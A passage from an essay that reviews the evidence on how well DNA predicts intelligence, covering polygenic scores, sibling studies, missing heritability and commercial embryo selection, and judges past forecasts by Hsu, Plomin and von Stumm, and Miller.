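The group's fullest analysis, *A genome-wide association study for extremely high intelligence* (2018), compared 1,238 people from the top 0.03% with 8,172 controls across the whole genome. Three variants in one gene, *ADAM12*, reached genome-wide significance, but none replicated in published GWAS of schooling or of intelligence in the normal range. To pass the threshold in this sample, a variant would have to appear to explain between 0.1% and 0.2% of the variance, and a GWAS of 54,000 ordinary people would almost certainly have detected an effect that large. The study also found a genetic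 correlation of 0.86 between extremely high intelligence and intelligence in the general population. The two therefore have most of their genetics in common, which is evidence against *ADAM12* mattering only at the very top of the scale. The *ADAM12* result was probably a false positive, or a real effect that chance had greatly inflated.

The design worked better for prediction. SNP heritability was 0.33, slightly above the usual range for ordinary people. A polygenic score built from these 1,238 people and their controls explained 1.6% of the variance in intelligence among 3,414 people of all abilities. A score from the 2015 GWAS of 53,949 people had explained about 1.2%. The comparison somewhat favors the high-IQ study, since the larger one had to combine results from many different tests, but each very bright person clearly added much more information than an ordinary one. Plomin's group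 had far too few of them to identify individual variants.

### The headlines of 2013

The strongest claim of 2013 came from the project's critics. The Center for Genetics and Society, a group that campaigns against the misuse of genetic technology, ran the headline *"Genius Genes" to be Named in Three Months, Says Chinese "Wunderkind"*. Zhao had said only that the data would be ready in three months. The data were not ready by then, and the findings planned for the summer never appeared.

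In other interviews Zhao was more careful. Larson reports in an MIT Technology Review profile that Zhao expected to find small variations in thousands of genes and was not looking for an IQ gene. Zhao also said that for the foreseeable future an IQ test would identify bright people more easily and accurately than sequencing their DNA. Both statements have held up well. Hsu complained that *DNA Dreams*, a documentary about the project, focused on genetic engineering and drugs to improve the mind, when the work was basic research "with no near term applications".

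The geneticist Daniel MacArthur, of Massachusetts General Hospital, made the most accurate forecast about the study itself. He told *Nature* that anyone who expected much useful data from it was "almost certainly wrong". Other geneticists had the same two objections, that the sample was too small and that intelligence was too complex. The Wall Street Journal reported that scientists expected to need tens of thousands of ordinary people to find even the first useful gene. That estimate was about right, and a sample of 2,200 very bright people was only about as useful as one of tens of thousands of ordinary people.

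Hsu later said on the Siddhartha Podcast that the lab could either use brute force, genotyping and testing as many people as possible, or look for outliers and check whether their DNA was special in any way. Brute force won easily, and the 2018 GWAS of 300,486 people had about fourteen times the statistical weight of the study Hsu had outlined at Google.

In *Q&A*, Pickard asked the Harvard geneticist George Church in 2024 about BGI's search for extremely intelligent people. Church mentioned Hsu's involvement in one such study and said that all these studies "tended to come up with very little". Church had not worked on the project and was just as unimpressed by GWAS in general, preferring experiments on mice and gene therapy. His judgment was too harsh on GWAS, since researchers had found many variants by then, but it was fair to the high-IQ studies, which had produced no variant that anyone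 could replicate. BGI had not published its results at all.

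## How well does DNA predict intelligence now?

The best predictors came from the large studies of ordinary people that overtook the search for exceptional ones. At the end of 2026, the best genetic score from academic researchers explains about 12% of the differences in general ability (g) among young British adults. Herasight, a company that sells genetic tests of IVF embryos, reports 16% for a short reasoning test but keeps its method for building the score secret. Genetic scores for schooling explain 12–16% of the differences in years of education. All these figures come from comparing people of European ancestry from different families. Comparing siblings gives lower figures, and researchers disagree about how much lower.

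### Building and testing a score

A polygenic score is a weighted sum of SNPs, with weights from a GWAS. Researchers have to test it on people who were not in that GWAS, because the weights partly reflect chance patterns in its sample. Lin, Procopio and colleagues (2025), in *Polygenic Score Prediction Within and Between Sibling Pairs*, wanted to test a score on British twins who had taken part in the 2018 GWAS of intelligence, so they obtained a version of its results that left the twins out.

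To test a polygenic score, researchers first predict the trait from age, sex and about ten numbers that summarise a person's ancestry. They then add the score and report how much more of the variance in the trait the prediction explains.

A score predicts better when it also includes SNPs that fall short of statistical significance. When Okbay and colleagues used only the roughly 3,800 SNPs significantly associated with schooling, the score explained 9.1% of the variance in schooling among younger Americans and 7.0% among Americans over 50. A score with more than a million SNPs explained 15.8% and 12.0%. About 40% of the larger score's predictive power therefore came from SNPs that were not individually significant.

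Accuracy also depends on the size of the GWAS. A standard approximation is

expected R² = h² × Nh² / (Nh² + M)

where h² is the SNP heritability, N is the number of people in the GWAS, and M is the effective number of stretches of DNA that people inherit independently, about 60,000 in Europeans. With h² set at 15% to fit the largest study, the formula matches the record for schooling fairly well.

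| People in the GWAS of schooling | Variance explained | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| 126,559 | 2.6% | 3.6% |
| 293,723 | 5.8% | 6.4% |
| 405,072 | 6.9% | 7.5% |
| 1,131,881 | 10.1% | 11.1% |
| 3,037,499 | 13.3% | 13.3% |

With a SNP heritability of 20% for intelligence, the formula implies that a polygenic score from a GWAS of 270,000 people would explain 9.5% of the variance, which is close to what researchers find. A million people would raise that to about 15%, and three million to about 18%. So polygenic scores for intelligence lag mainly because so few genotyped people have taken an intelligence test, but larger samples alone could never raise the variance explained above 20%.

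### What the scores predict in unrelated people

Lin and colleagues tested the 2018 intelligence score on twins born in England and Wales between 1994 and 1996, using one twin from each pair. It explained 4% of the variance in cognitive ability in childhood, 6% in adolescence and 8% in adulthood, averaged over general, verbal and nonverbal ability. Twin studies similarly find that heritability rises with age.

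*Charting the cognitive development of children using adult ‘polygenic g scores’* reports that combining the intelligence score with the schooling score raised the variance explained in g at age 25 from 9% to 12%. The combined score explained 15% for a g factor estimated from tests at several ages, which is less noisy than a single test. When a score explains 12% of the variance, the typical error of a predicted IQ is 14.1 points, compared with 15 for guessing 100 for everyone.

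Researchers can also improve polygenic scores without recruiting more people. In the preprint of *Imputation of fluid intelligence scores reduces ascertainment bias*, van den Berg and colleagues found that estimating missing UK Biobank test scores from other data made polygenic scores 15% more accurate on average in other samples. This is a relative gain, so a score that explained 8% of the variance would explain about 9%.

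The schooling score is more useful for comparing large groups than for predicting how individuals will do. Among the Americans in Okbay and colleagues' two samples, about 7% of people in the lowest tenth of scores had a college degree. In the highest tenth, 53% of the older people and 71% of the younger ones had one. But education varied so much among people with the same score that Okbay and colleagues say it can't meaningfully predict how far one person will go.

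Surprisingly, the schooling score predicts exam results better than it predicts schooling itself. In the British twins, it explained 18% of the variance in results on GCSEs, the exams that pupils in England and Wales take at 16, but only 8% in educational attainment and 2% in university grades. A forecaster might count exam results to claim the highest accuracy for "intelligence", but those results also depend on effort, teaching and family background.

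### Why the figure falls when siblings are compared

Two siblings have the same parents and ancestors, and usually the same home, but they can differ at a SNP by chance. If the sibling with the higher polygenic score also tends to do better on tests, the likely cause is a direct effect of DNA.

An ordinary GWAS compares people from different families, so its results also reflect the influence of parents, ancestry and mate choice. The usual statistical adjustment for ancestry is incomplete. When people choose partners like themselves, a child who inherits one favourable variant is slightly more likely to have inherited others elsewhere in the genome, so the estimated effect of each variant includes part of the others' effects.

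Howe, Nivard and colleagues (2022) ran the largest sibling study, *Within-sibship genome-wide association analyses decrease bias in estimates of direct genetic effects*. They combined data from 178,076 siblings in 77,832 families across 19 studies, though not everyone had data on every trait. For each SNP, they calculated the average number of copies of one allele among the siblings in a family, then tested whether siblings with more copies than that average had higher values of the trait. If one sibling has two copies and the other has one, the family average is 1.5, and the test uses the differences of +0.5 and −0.5.

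Compared with an ordinary GWAS of the same people, the associations shrank by 47% for schooling, 22% for cognitive ability and 10% for height. The estimate for cognitive ability was imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 6% to 37%. For most physical measurements, such as cholesterol and blood pressure, the researchers found little or no shrinkage.

The loss is greater when measured in variance, because variance depends on the square of an effect. If effects shrink by 22%, the variance they account for falls to 0.78², or 61% of what it was. Howe and colleagues estimated SNP heritability for cognitive ability at 24% by the ordinary method. The expected figure among siblings was therefore about 15%, and they found 14%. For schooling, the estimate fell from 13% to 4%, also about as expected.

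Later tests of whole polygenic scores agree less well. The table gives each score's standardised effect, which is roughly how many standard deviations the trait rises for each standard deviation increase in the score. In unrelated people, squaring this number gives the share of variance the score explains.

| Trait and sample | Unrelated people | Siblings | Siblings' effect as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
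| g, British adults of about 25 (Lin and colleagues) | 0.30 | 0.15 | 51% |
| Educational attainment, same sample | 0.29 | 0.17 | 58% |
| Height, same sample | 0.61 | 0.53 | 87% |
| Reasoning test, UK Biobank (Herasight) | 0.41 | 0.36 | 88% |
| Ten tests combined, American children of 9–10 (Herasight) | 0.38 | 0.36 | 96% |

The two teams use slightly different scales for siblings, but the difference is too small to explain why the effect on g halves in one sample and hardly changes in another. Sampling error explains part of the gap. Lin and colleagues had about 1,000 pairs of fraternal twins for g, and their adult result is compatible with a share anywhere from about a quarter to three-quarters. But they found shares between 50% and 60% for g at every stage from childhood on, so something else probably differs too, such as the tests or the makeup of the scores. Okbay and colleagues found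 earlier that adjusting for parents' DNA matters far less for cognitive performance than for schooling, which fits Herasight's results better.

Either way, a score is a weak predictor of which of two siblings will do better. If siblings' test results correlate at 0.5, the sibling with the higher score also has the higher test result in about 55% of pairs when the effect is 0.15, and in about 62% when it is 0.36.

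Lin and colleagues object to calling the rest of the prediction "bias". Someone who wants to know which children in a country are likely to struggle with reading can use any reliable association, whatever its cause. When they adjusted for family income, parents' education and parents' jobs, the average effect in unrelated people fell from 0.24 to 0.17, while the effect between siblings stayed at 0.13. This suggests social background accounts for much of the difference. Their argument is sound for predictions about unrelated people, but it doesn't apply to a couple choosing between embryos.

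### Is 14% the ceiling?

Sasha Gusev, a statistical geneticist, wrote the best-known case against embryo selection for IQ, *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*. It relies on two numbers. A score built from common SNPs could explain at most 14% of the variance in IQ through direct effects, and current scores explain 4.9%. SNP heritability sets the limit, so researchers can know it before collecting the data, which Gusev notes people find odd.

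The 14% is Howe and colleagues' estimate for siblings, and it is too uncertain to treat as a firm ceiling. The drop from 24% to 14% has a p-value of 0.011, which implies a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way, so the data are compatible with a drop of anywhere from 2 to 18 points.

Geneticists have since run a family-based GWAS of 34 traits in 17 cohorts. When a parent's DNA was missing, they estimated it from the DNA of the children and the other parent, which gives more precise results than comparing siblings alone. They used only variants they could determine almost perfectly, because less certain ones did not follow the rules of inheritance within families. They warned that Howe and colleagues' looser standard may have affected the earlier results. They found a clear drop in SNP heritability for schooling, height, smoking, depression and women's age at first birth,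 but not for cognitive performance. For schooling, about 48% of the variation in ordinary GWAS effects was unrelated to direct effects. They thought the main cause of such distortions was probably ancestry differences that the usual adjustments had missed.

The ceiling also depends on which tests people took and on counting only common SNPs. Unreliable tests lower it. If only 60% of the variance in a test is stable, as in UK Biobank, 14% of the variance in test scores corresponds to 23% of the stable part. Including rare variants in a score would raise its ceiling.

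The second number, 4.9%, which Gusev credits to Okbay and colleagues, corresponds to a sibling effect of about 0.22. That is between the 0.15 (about 2%) found by Lin and colleagues and the 0.36 (nearly 13%) that Herasight found in UK Biobank. If Herasight's result is right, the 4.9% is out of date, and Herasight's score has already almost reached the supposed limit. That limit would then probably be too low, since the company's researchers had far too little data to build a perfect score.

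### The gap between twins and DNA

Twin studies put the heritability of general ability at about 50%. Common SNPs account for 20–30% of the variance, and the best polygenic scores explain 12–16%. Bigger samples can close the gap between the scores and the SNP heritability, but not what geneticists call missing heritability, the gap between the SNP and twin estimates.

Lin and colleagues argue that the usual comparison understates the gap between twin and SNP estimates of heritability. SNP heritability estimated from unrelated people includes effects of ancestry and mate choice that differ between families. Twin studies count these effects as shared environment rather than genetic, because they make identical and fraternal twins alike to the same degree. A like-for-like comparison would set the 50% from twins against a figure closer to the 14% from siblings.

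Wainschtein and colleagues ran the best test so far of whether rare variants fill the gap, using whole genomes from 347,630 unrelated people in UK Biobank. This let them include about 40 million variants, down to those found in only one in 10,000 copies of the genome in the population. They compared the heritability they estimated from these variants with an estimate from 171,446 pairs of relatives in the same database, who had taken the same tests.

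| Trait | Heritability from whole genomes | Heritability from relatives | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning test | 32.8% | 40.5% | 81% |
| Schooling | 34.7% | 40.9% | 85% |
| Average of 34 traits | 28.4% | | 88% |

The difference for the reasoning test could be due to chance (p = 0.08), but the difference for schooling was too large to be explained that way. Rare variants accounted for 43% of the whole-genome heritability of schooling, the largest share for any of the 34 traits. The average was about 22%.

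According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Good News Is That One Side Has Definitively Won*, both camps agreed that the study had resolved the debate but disagreed about who had won. People who trust twin studies can say that whole-genome data account for more than four-fifths of the heritability estimated from relatives. Sceptics can reply that the estimate from relatives was only about 40%, well below many twin estimates for adults.

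Much of that remaining difference may be due to measurement error in the test. Dividing 32.8% by the test's reliability of about 0.6 gives 54%, close to what twin studies find with longer tests. Herasight's researchers made the same argument for common SNPs, raising the estimate from 22% to more than 35%. They checked the correction by simulating a trait with a known heritability of 35%, adding increasing amounts of noise, and recovering the correct heritability each time. The simulation shows that the correction works when errors are random, but not that everything left after removing the errors is a direct effect of DNA.

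The whole-genome estimates have the same weakness. They come from unrelated people, so they may include the influence of parents and ancestry. Wainschtein and colleagues found that their first estimates for the reasoning test and for schooling were too high, because the usual ancestry measures missed fine differences between regions of Britain. They corrected for this using people's birthplaces. Rare variants are the hardest to correct for, since most arose recently and remain concentrated in particular places. Schooling affects where people move, so the unusually large share for schooling could partly reflect regional differences that remain after the correction.

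Several of the researchers, including the first author and one of the two supervisors, work at Illumina, which sells whole-genome sequencing machines. The company benefits from evidence that sequencing whole genomes finds much that cheap chips miss, though the comparison with relatives would have exposed any very large exaggeration.

Researchers can estimate how much rare variants contribute in total, but they also have yet to identify most of the ones that matter. Across the 34 traits, the team found 11,243 associations with common variants and 886 with rare ones. On average, the rare ones accounted for 11% of the rare-variant heritability. Until researchers find many more, rare variants can add little to a prediction of intelligence.

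### Rare variants in adults and children

Geneticists have had more success with rare variants that damage a gene outright. They search the exome, the small part of the genome that codes for proteins, and usually analyse all the damaging variants in a gene together because too few people carry any single one. Van den Berg and colleagues raised the number of genes linked to intelligence this way from five to 26 by adding estimated test scores. Researchers already knew that 14 of them were involved in developmental disorders. Most carriers in UK Biobank had no such diagnosis, so the same kind of damage can lower a person's score without causing a recognised condition.

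Damaged genes are nearly always associated with lower scores, as Plomin's study of very bright Americans had also suggested. The researchers found one exception in *CADPS2*, where variants that cut short the protein were associated with more schooling but not with intelligence.

Rare variants in the exome account for only about 1% of the variance in adult cognitive performance, though they have large effects on some carriers.

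The Wellcome Sanger Institute's *Links between genetics and cognition change across childhood*, published in July 2026, describes a study by Malawsky and colleagues of 6,495 British children with IQ scores at ages 4, 8 and 16. Rare damaging variants were most strongly associated with IQ at age 4, and the association weakened by age 16. The association between common variants and IQ grew stronger over the same period. The researchers estimated many of the scores statistically, especially at age 4, when only about 1,000 children had taken the test, but they found similar patterns in a second British sample and in UK Biobank.

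The analysis of families suggested that direct effects caused both trends. Common variants associated with adult ability came to matter more as the children grew up, even after the team accounted for the parents' DNA. For rare variants, the comparison included only 958 children whose parents' exomes had also been sequenced. Common variants gained influence mostly among children with high IQ scores, while damaging rare variants lost influence mostly among children with low scores.

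At their strongest, the effects of rare damaging variants were about as large as those of premature birth or maternal illness during pregnancy. The fading of these effects with age may explain why a parent can carry a variant linked to intellectual disability without any obvious effect while their child has the condition. It also complicates testing at birth, because a variant that predicts a delay at age 4 may predict much less about the same person at 16.

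### Accuracy outside European ancestry

Nearly everyone in the large GWAS has European ancestry, and the scores predict less well in people of other ancestries. Many SNPs are predictive only because they tend to be inherited with a nearby variant that has the real effect. In a population with a different history, the two may occur together less often, so the SNP's weight is wrong. Some variants also differ in frequency between populations or are missing from the original GWAS.

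Herasight measured the drop in the American children. Its score's effect was 89% as large in Hispanic children as in white children, 66% as large in African Americans and 59% as large in East Asians. The score explained about 44% as much variance in African Americans as in white children, and about 35% as much in East Asians. The East Asian estimate comes from only 136 children. The company also gives an effect of 88% for South Asians, but that estimate is almost meaningless because it comes from only 42 children.

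This loss is much smaller than that of the older schooling score cited by Lala and Feldman, which explained only about an eighth as much of the variance in African Americans as in people of European ancestry. This may be partly because a schooling score depends more on social patterns specific to one population. The lower accuracy also means researchers can't use average scores to compare the abilities of different populations, since a difference between averages may reflect only how well the SNPs track the causal variants in each.

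Whole-genome sequencing has not yet solved this problem. Wainschtein and colleagues limited their analysis to people of European ancestry because UK Biobank had fewer than 12,000 people in every other ancestry group, too few to study rare variants.

### Scores for sale

Several companies now sell polygenic scores for embryos, and most advertise disease risks. Orchid, for example, offers scores for schizophrenia, cancer and Alzheimer's disease. Genomic Prediction, which Stephen Hsu co-founded, and Herasight also combine disease risks into a single measure of each embryo's expected health, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*. Herasight also predicts IQ and has published the most detailed validation.

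Its researchers built the score mainly from UK Biobank's reasoning test and set aside all the siblings in the database to test it on. They added data on related traits but left out schooling because it predicts poorly within families. In 4,642 sibling pairs, the score explained 16.4% of the variance in test results when they ignored family, and it kept 88% of its effect when they compared siblings with each other.

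The company then corrected for noise in the test by dividing each effect by the square root of the test's reliability. The ordinary effect rose from 0.41 to 0.52, which explains 27% of the variance, and the effect between siblings rose from 0.36 to 0.46, which explains 21%. This correction is reasonable, since parents care about a child's ability rather than the child's score on a two-minute test. But a single test without random error still isn't a measure of g. The researchers partly addressed this by estimating g from eight UK Biobank tests, which gave a sibling effect of 0.44. Even if the 27% is right, the typical error of a predicted IQ is still 12.8 points.

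More fundamentally, outsiders can't check the score. The company sells it and so will not release its weights or the full method. All three reviewers first asked for the missing details. Two later accepted the company's reasons for withholding them, and one strongly recommended rejection. The editors published the paper with a note that nobody could independently verify the variance figures without the algorithm. They also disclosed that one of the journal's associate editors consults for the company, and said this editor had no part in the decision.

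The claimed accuracy is high but possible. By the formula above, explaining 16.4% of the variance in a test with a SNP heritability of 23% takes a GWAS of about 650,000 people. Herasight had measured test scores for 182,276. It also used estimated scores, data on related traits, and a method that gives more weight to SNPs in parts of the genome with known functions. These are all recognised ways to improve a polygenic score, but it is hard for outsiders to tell whether together they make up the difference.

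Testing in the same database can make a score look more accurate than it is, because the siblings took the same test as the people used to build it. The results from the American children are more convincing because those children belonged to a separate study and took different tests, and the score still explained about 14% of the variance. With only 736 pairs, however, the sibling effect of 0.36 could easily be as low as 0.26. The company also built a simpler score from published data and reports that its conclusions about siblings held for that one too. Other researchers can repeat the analysis with the simpler score, but it doesn't confirm the accuracy of the company's product.

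Gusev objects that under the 14% ceiling, even a perfect score would gain only about 6 IQ points from choosing among ten embryos. Gusev also notes that in UK Biobank family data, the direct effects of variants on cognitive ability correlated at −0.59 with the effects of the same variants in parents. Taken literally, variants that raise a child's ability when the child inherits them would tend to lower it when only the parents carry them. Hardly anyone believes this, and the researchers who found it suspected that UK Biobank's unusual mix of volunteers had distorted the result. But a simulation with strong selection of this kind produced a correlation of only −0.26, and Gusev concludes that the data contain some confounding that nobody understands yet. A company can reply that its sibling comparisons measure direct effects whatever the parents' variants do, but these comparisons depend on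 the same volunteers.

Side effects are the other main worry, since variants associated with higher intelligence also tend to raise the risk of autism. Herasight's researchers looked for such effects on 20 psychological traits in American children aged 9 or 10. Children with higher scores tended to have fewer symptoms of ADHD, fewer psychotic-like experiences and slightly fewer autistic traits. This is mildly reassuring, but the children came from the general population, and their autistic traits were measured by questionnaire rather than by clinical diagnosis. The researchers also compared children from different families in this analysis, so the result could reflect family background. They acknowledge that they need larger samples of siblings to confirm it.

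## Whose forecasts came closest?

Nobody forecast exactly what geneticists have achieved, a genetic score that explains about 12%, or perhaps 16%, of the differences in g. *The new genetics of intelligence* (Plomin and von Stumm, 2018) came closest, but the results of the large studies were already coming in. Stephen Hsu made a much bolder forecast in 2013, before anyone had found a reliable variant for intelligence itself. He correctly predicted that thousands of variants would matter and that a shortage of test scores would delay the work, but he expected a far more accurate predictor, probably by 2024. The psychologist Eric Turkheimer, the best-known sceptic, doubted that the search would ever explain how minds develop. So far it hasn't, but he was wrong to expect prediction to stay as poor as it was in 2013.

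### Hsu's million people

In a February blog post, Hsu (2013) guessed that prediction from DNA would be a solved problem once researchers had DNA and trait data for "of order millions" of people. In the interview with Muehlhauser later that year, he said he would be surprised if data on that scale did not yield a model that captured "say, 50%" of the variance in g, with a typical error of about 10 IQ points.

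The following year he forecast higher accuracy and added dates. In *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (2014), Hsu suggested that a predictor might capture 60–70% of the variance, with an error of about 8 IQ points, and that building it would probably take data from about a million people. He thought researchers would reach that number within five years for height, which people can report themselves, and "perhaps within the next decade" for cognitive ability. In the paper's introduction he predicted success for both traits within ten years, without the "perhaps". He repeated the date that October in the Nautilus article *Super-Intelligent Humans Are Coming*, but said the work would need millions of people and predicted an error of less than 10 points.

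Few specialists would have committed to a number. The researchers behind the 2011 GWAS of intelligence recall in *Those evenings of the brain when not a moon disclose a sign* that they assumed they would need thousands of people, but did not know whether they might need hundreds of thousands or even more than a million.

Hsu used height as a model because it is about as heritable as g, seemed to depend on about as many variants, and is much easier to measure. His forecast also depended on the effects of those variants adding up. Relatives resemble one another in IQ roughly in proportion to the DNA they share, as they would if each variant acted separately, and cattle breeders already predicted milk yields by adding up effects. Interactions between variants also matter less when the variants are rare. If one copy in ten is the rare version, only about one person in a hundred has two copies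 of it.

To estimate how many variants affect a trait, Hsu's group counted the SNPs at which each pair among several thousand people differed. The average pair differed at 261,000 SNPs, give or take 1,500. Pairs one standard deviation apart in height or test scores seemed to differ at about 40 more. If s variants affect the trait and the rarer version of each has frequency f, one standard deviation corresponds to roughly √(f × s) variants. Setting this equal to 40 makes f × s about 1,600, so s is between 8,000 and 16,000 if f is between 0.1 and 0.2.

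This was weak evidence, because the group put the chance error at 50 to 100 SNPs, more than the 40 it was trying to detect. Hsu acknowledged the problem but argued that the number of variants could not be much above 10,000, or the signal would have been clear. He argued that it could not be very low either, since small GWAS would then have found some of them.

The step from 10,000 variants to a million people relied on compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics about recovering a signal from fewer measurements than it has unknowns. Finding the effects of p SNPs from n people amounts to solving n equations for p unknowns. With a million SNPs, that would normally take more than a million people. But if only s of the SNPs have any effect, far fewer people are enough:

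n > C × s × log p

where C depends on the kind of data. The method, called the lasso, looks for effects that fit the data while penalising their total size, which pushes most of them to exactly zero. The known theorems did not cover real genomes, in which neighbouring SNPs tend to go together, so Hsu's group ran simulations with real genotypes. For a heritability of 50% and a million SNPs, C × log p came to about 30, so 10,000 variants would require 300,000 people. Below that threshold the lasso would miss most of the variants, and above it the method would find nearly all of them at once.

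Hsu usually said a million rather than 300,000. He gave four reasons in *Phase Transitions and Genomic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2017): there might be more than 10,000 variants, common SNPs might account for less than half the variance, test scores are noisy, and a million is a round number.

A standard GWAS calculation gives a similar result. If 10,000 SNPs contribute equally to a heritability of 50%, each explains 0.005% of the variance, and a GWAS needs about 800,000 people for an 80% chance of detecting any given one. So the forecast depended far more on the guess of 10,000 variants than on the unfamiliar mathematics.

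### What happened with height

In 2017 Hsu's group used the lasso on UK Biobank data to build a height predictor that explained about 40% of the variance. Hsu wrote that the results were consistent with a trait that had about 10,000 variants and a heritability of 50%. He later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the jump in accuracy "occurred just where we said it was going to occur".

In 2022 Loïc Yengo and colleagues published a GWAS of height in 5.4 million people. It found 12,111 independent SNPs, close to Hsu's forecast of 10,000. Together these SNPs accounted for nearly all the heritability that common SNPs can explain, but only about 40% of the variance in height among people of European ancestry. A score that used all the SNPs in the study explained about 45%.

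| | Height: forecast in 2014 | Height: result | Intelligence: forecast in 2014 | Intelligence: result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | By 2019 | 2017 | Perhaps by 2024 | Not yet |
| People | About a million | About half a million | About a million | 490,700, many with estimated scores |
| Variance explained | 60–70% | About 40% | 60–70% | 12–16% |

For height, Hsu was right about the number of variants, but he overestimated the time and sample size needed, as well as the accuracy that would result. A larger sample could not have closed the gap in accuracy. Increasing the sample tenfold raised accuracy by only about five percentage points, because the smaller sample had already captured most of what common SNPs can explain.

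### Why 50% was too much to expect

Hsu overestimated accuracy for intelligence by even more, largely because everyone's estimate of SNP heritability was too high at the time. Hsu cited a 2011 study by Davies and colleagues that put it at 51% for fluid intelligence. By 2016 the pseudonymous essayist Gwern had pooled several estimates in *Embryo selection* and arrived at more than 33%, or more than 44% with better tests. In 2018 Plomin and von Stumm used 25%. The table shows the accuracy each figure implies for a GWAS of a million people, using the formula that relates a score's accuracy to the size of the GWAS.

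| SNP heritability | Where the figure comes from | Variance explained with a million people | Typical error, in IQ points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | Davies and colleagues, 2011 | 46% | 11.1 |
| 33% | Gwern, 2016 | 28% | 12.7 |
| 25% | Plomin and von Stumm, 2018 | 20% | 13.4 |
| 20% | The value that fits present scores | 15% | 13.8 |

The forecast of "say, 50%" was reasonable given the best figure available in 2013, but the 2014 forecast of 60–70% was not, at least for a predictor built from common SNPs. That range is also higher than the average heritability in twin studies, so no DNA test could reach it unless the true heritability is well above that average. Hsu believed the true heritability might be as high as 80%.

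Better tests would help. If Herasight's correction for noisy test scores is right, and common SNPs account for about 35% of the variance in a reliable test, a polygenic score based on a million well-tested people would explain about 30%. Getting to 50% would probably require rare variants too, and finding enough of those would take far more than a million people.

### The test scores nobody collected

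Hsu's forecast depended on a sample of a million people with both DNA data and g scores, and nobody has assembled such a sample. He had told Muehlhauser that the test scores would be the hard part. In 2014 he also pointed out that institutions might already hold more than a million genotypes between them, but that probably no single trait had been measured in all those people.

In the same paper Hsu calculated that one very rich person could fund a crash programme for less than $100 million, with genotyping at under $50 a person. That would pay for genotyping a million people but leave little for an hour of careful testing each. No benefactor came forward. Millions of Americans have taken the SAT or the armed forces' entrance test, both of which Hsu considers good enough, but no one has matched such scores to DNA for anywhere near that many people.

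Hsu could not use the lasso, the method that had worked for height, on the 2018 study of schooling in 1.1 million people. The lasso needs each person's data, and Hsu (2018) noted in *SSGAC EA3* that the consortium had combined only summary results from its many groups. The study also measured schooling rather than intelligence.

In a 2021 blog post, *Kathryn Paige Harden Profile in The New Yorker (Behavior Genetics)*, Hsu wrote that his predictions had "mostly been validated". He said progress on intelligence had been slow because too few people had been tested well. As evidence that good data would help, he said his group had used about 100,000 UK Biobank test scores to build a predictor roughly as powerful as the one built from data on 1.1 million people's schooling.

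But he had also changed the forecast. In 2013 he expected data from a million people to reveal most of the additive variance in g. In the 2021 post he wrote that he had expected a sample of that size to capture most of the *common SNP* heritability, and that such a predictor might correlate with ability at 0.5 or 0.6. That would explain 25–36% of the variance, about half of what he suggested in 2014. The new forecast is much more plausible but still untested.

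The comparisons between siblings suggest that embryo selection would raise IQ by less than Hsu predicted. He wrote in 2014 that parents choosing among ten embryos could gain about 15 IQ points. Even a score that explained 65% of the variance, all of it through direct effects, would give them about 13. With Howe and colleagues' figure of 14%, the gain is about 6. Hsu said in 2021 that his group's score for cognitive ability lost less of its predictive power when comparing siblings than scores for schooling do, but later studies of such scores disagree about how large the loss is.

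### A cautious forecast in 2018

Plomin and the psychologist Sophie von Stumm extrapolated from a short series of results. Scores from GWAS of intelligence had explained 1% of the variance with 54,000 people, 3% with 78,000 and 4% with 280,000. Scores for schooling had explained 2% with 125,000 people, 3% with 294,000 and more than 10% with 1.1 million, the last figure coming from preliminary results a consortium member had shared with them. They expected scores for intelligence to make a similar jump to more than 10% once a GWAS included a million people. They thought it safe to assume that scores could eventually approach 25%, and that going further would take new methods such as whole-genome sequencing.

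Researchers combined the 2018 scores for intelligence and schooling and passed 10% without the million people, so Plomin and von Stumm had underestimated how much the existing data could explain. Their starting figure of 4% was probably low partly because researchers often tested the scores on children and teenagers. In adults, scores from much the same data explain 8–9%.

They were less accurate in a shorter-term forecast, that the new schooling score alone would explain more than 10% of the variance in intelligence. When the study came out later that year, even scores that combined schooling with cognitive data explained only 7–10% of the variance in cognitive performance. They also predicted that consumer genetics companies would routinely offer genetic scores for IQ. Herasight offers them for embryos, but this is not routine in the industry.

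Plomin and von Stumm's forecast was easier to get right than Hsu's because it set no date and predicted only a fifth of the accuracy that Hsu did ("say, 50%"). They had also seen most of the relevant data, and Plomin may have become more cautious after three false starts.

### Miller's crisis

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller had expected the field to be in public trouble long before then. In *The coming crisis in human genetics*, published in *The Economist*'s preview of 2010, Miller (2009) wrote that geneticists were privately troubled by their failure to find the genes behind heritable traits, and predicted that the crisis would become public within the year. GWAS had linked a couple of hundred variants to a few traits, but he wrote that these findings typically did not replicate and never explained more than a tiny fraction of any interesting trait.

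Miller had a point about intelligence. The best scan had yielded six SNPs of doubtful value, and most of the candidate genes had failed to replicate or soon would. But for traits with larger samples, GWAS hits that passed the strict threshold usually replicated. *Finding the missing heritability*, a reply on the geneticist Razib Khan's website, granted that the known variants accounted for only about 5% in the cases of height and type 2 diabetes, but called the rest an open research question rather than a crisis. In March 2011, the blogger Collins (2011) noted in *Crisis in human genetics?* that 2010 had ended without any crisis he knew of.

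Miller's other forecasts did better. He expected the price of a genome to fall below $1,000 within a few years, and Hsu put it at about $1,000 in 2014. He also expected huge sequencing projects in Europe, and UK Biobank carried one out, but he was wrong that squeamishness would prevent American science funding for similar projects. He wrote that someone would solve missing heritability "sooner or later". Sixteen years later, Wainschtein and colleagues recovered an average of 88% of the heritability estimated from relatives across 34 traits.

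Miller was most alarmed that sequencing would identify the many genes behind mental differences between populations. It has not, and average polygenic scores can't show whether genes contribute to such differences, because the scores are less accurate for people of non-European ancestry.

Miller's worry had changed by the time he wrote *Chinese Eugenics* (2013), a short essay for the website Edge. He feared that China's population policies would leave America and Europe as "also-rans" because Westerners refused to take heredity seriously. Yet some of the companies that now sell genetic scores for embryos are American. One of them, Genomic Prediction, tests embryos from clinics around the world at its laboratory in New Jersey.

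### Turkheimer's gloomy prospect

Turkheimer had made a more serious argument earlier. The phrase "gloomy prospect" comes from a 1987 article in which Plomin and Denise Daniels asked why children in the same family turn out so different. One possibility was that the causes were accidents, illnesses and other chance events. They called this prospect gloomy because researchers would have nothing systematic to study, and they preferred to look for other causes.

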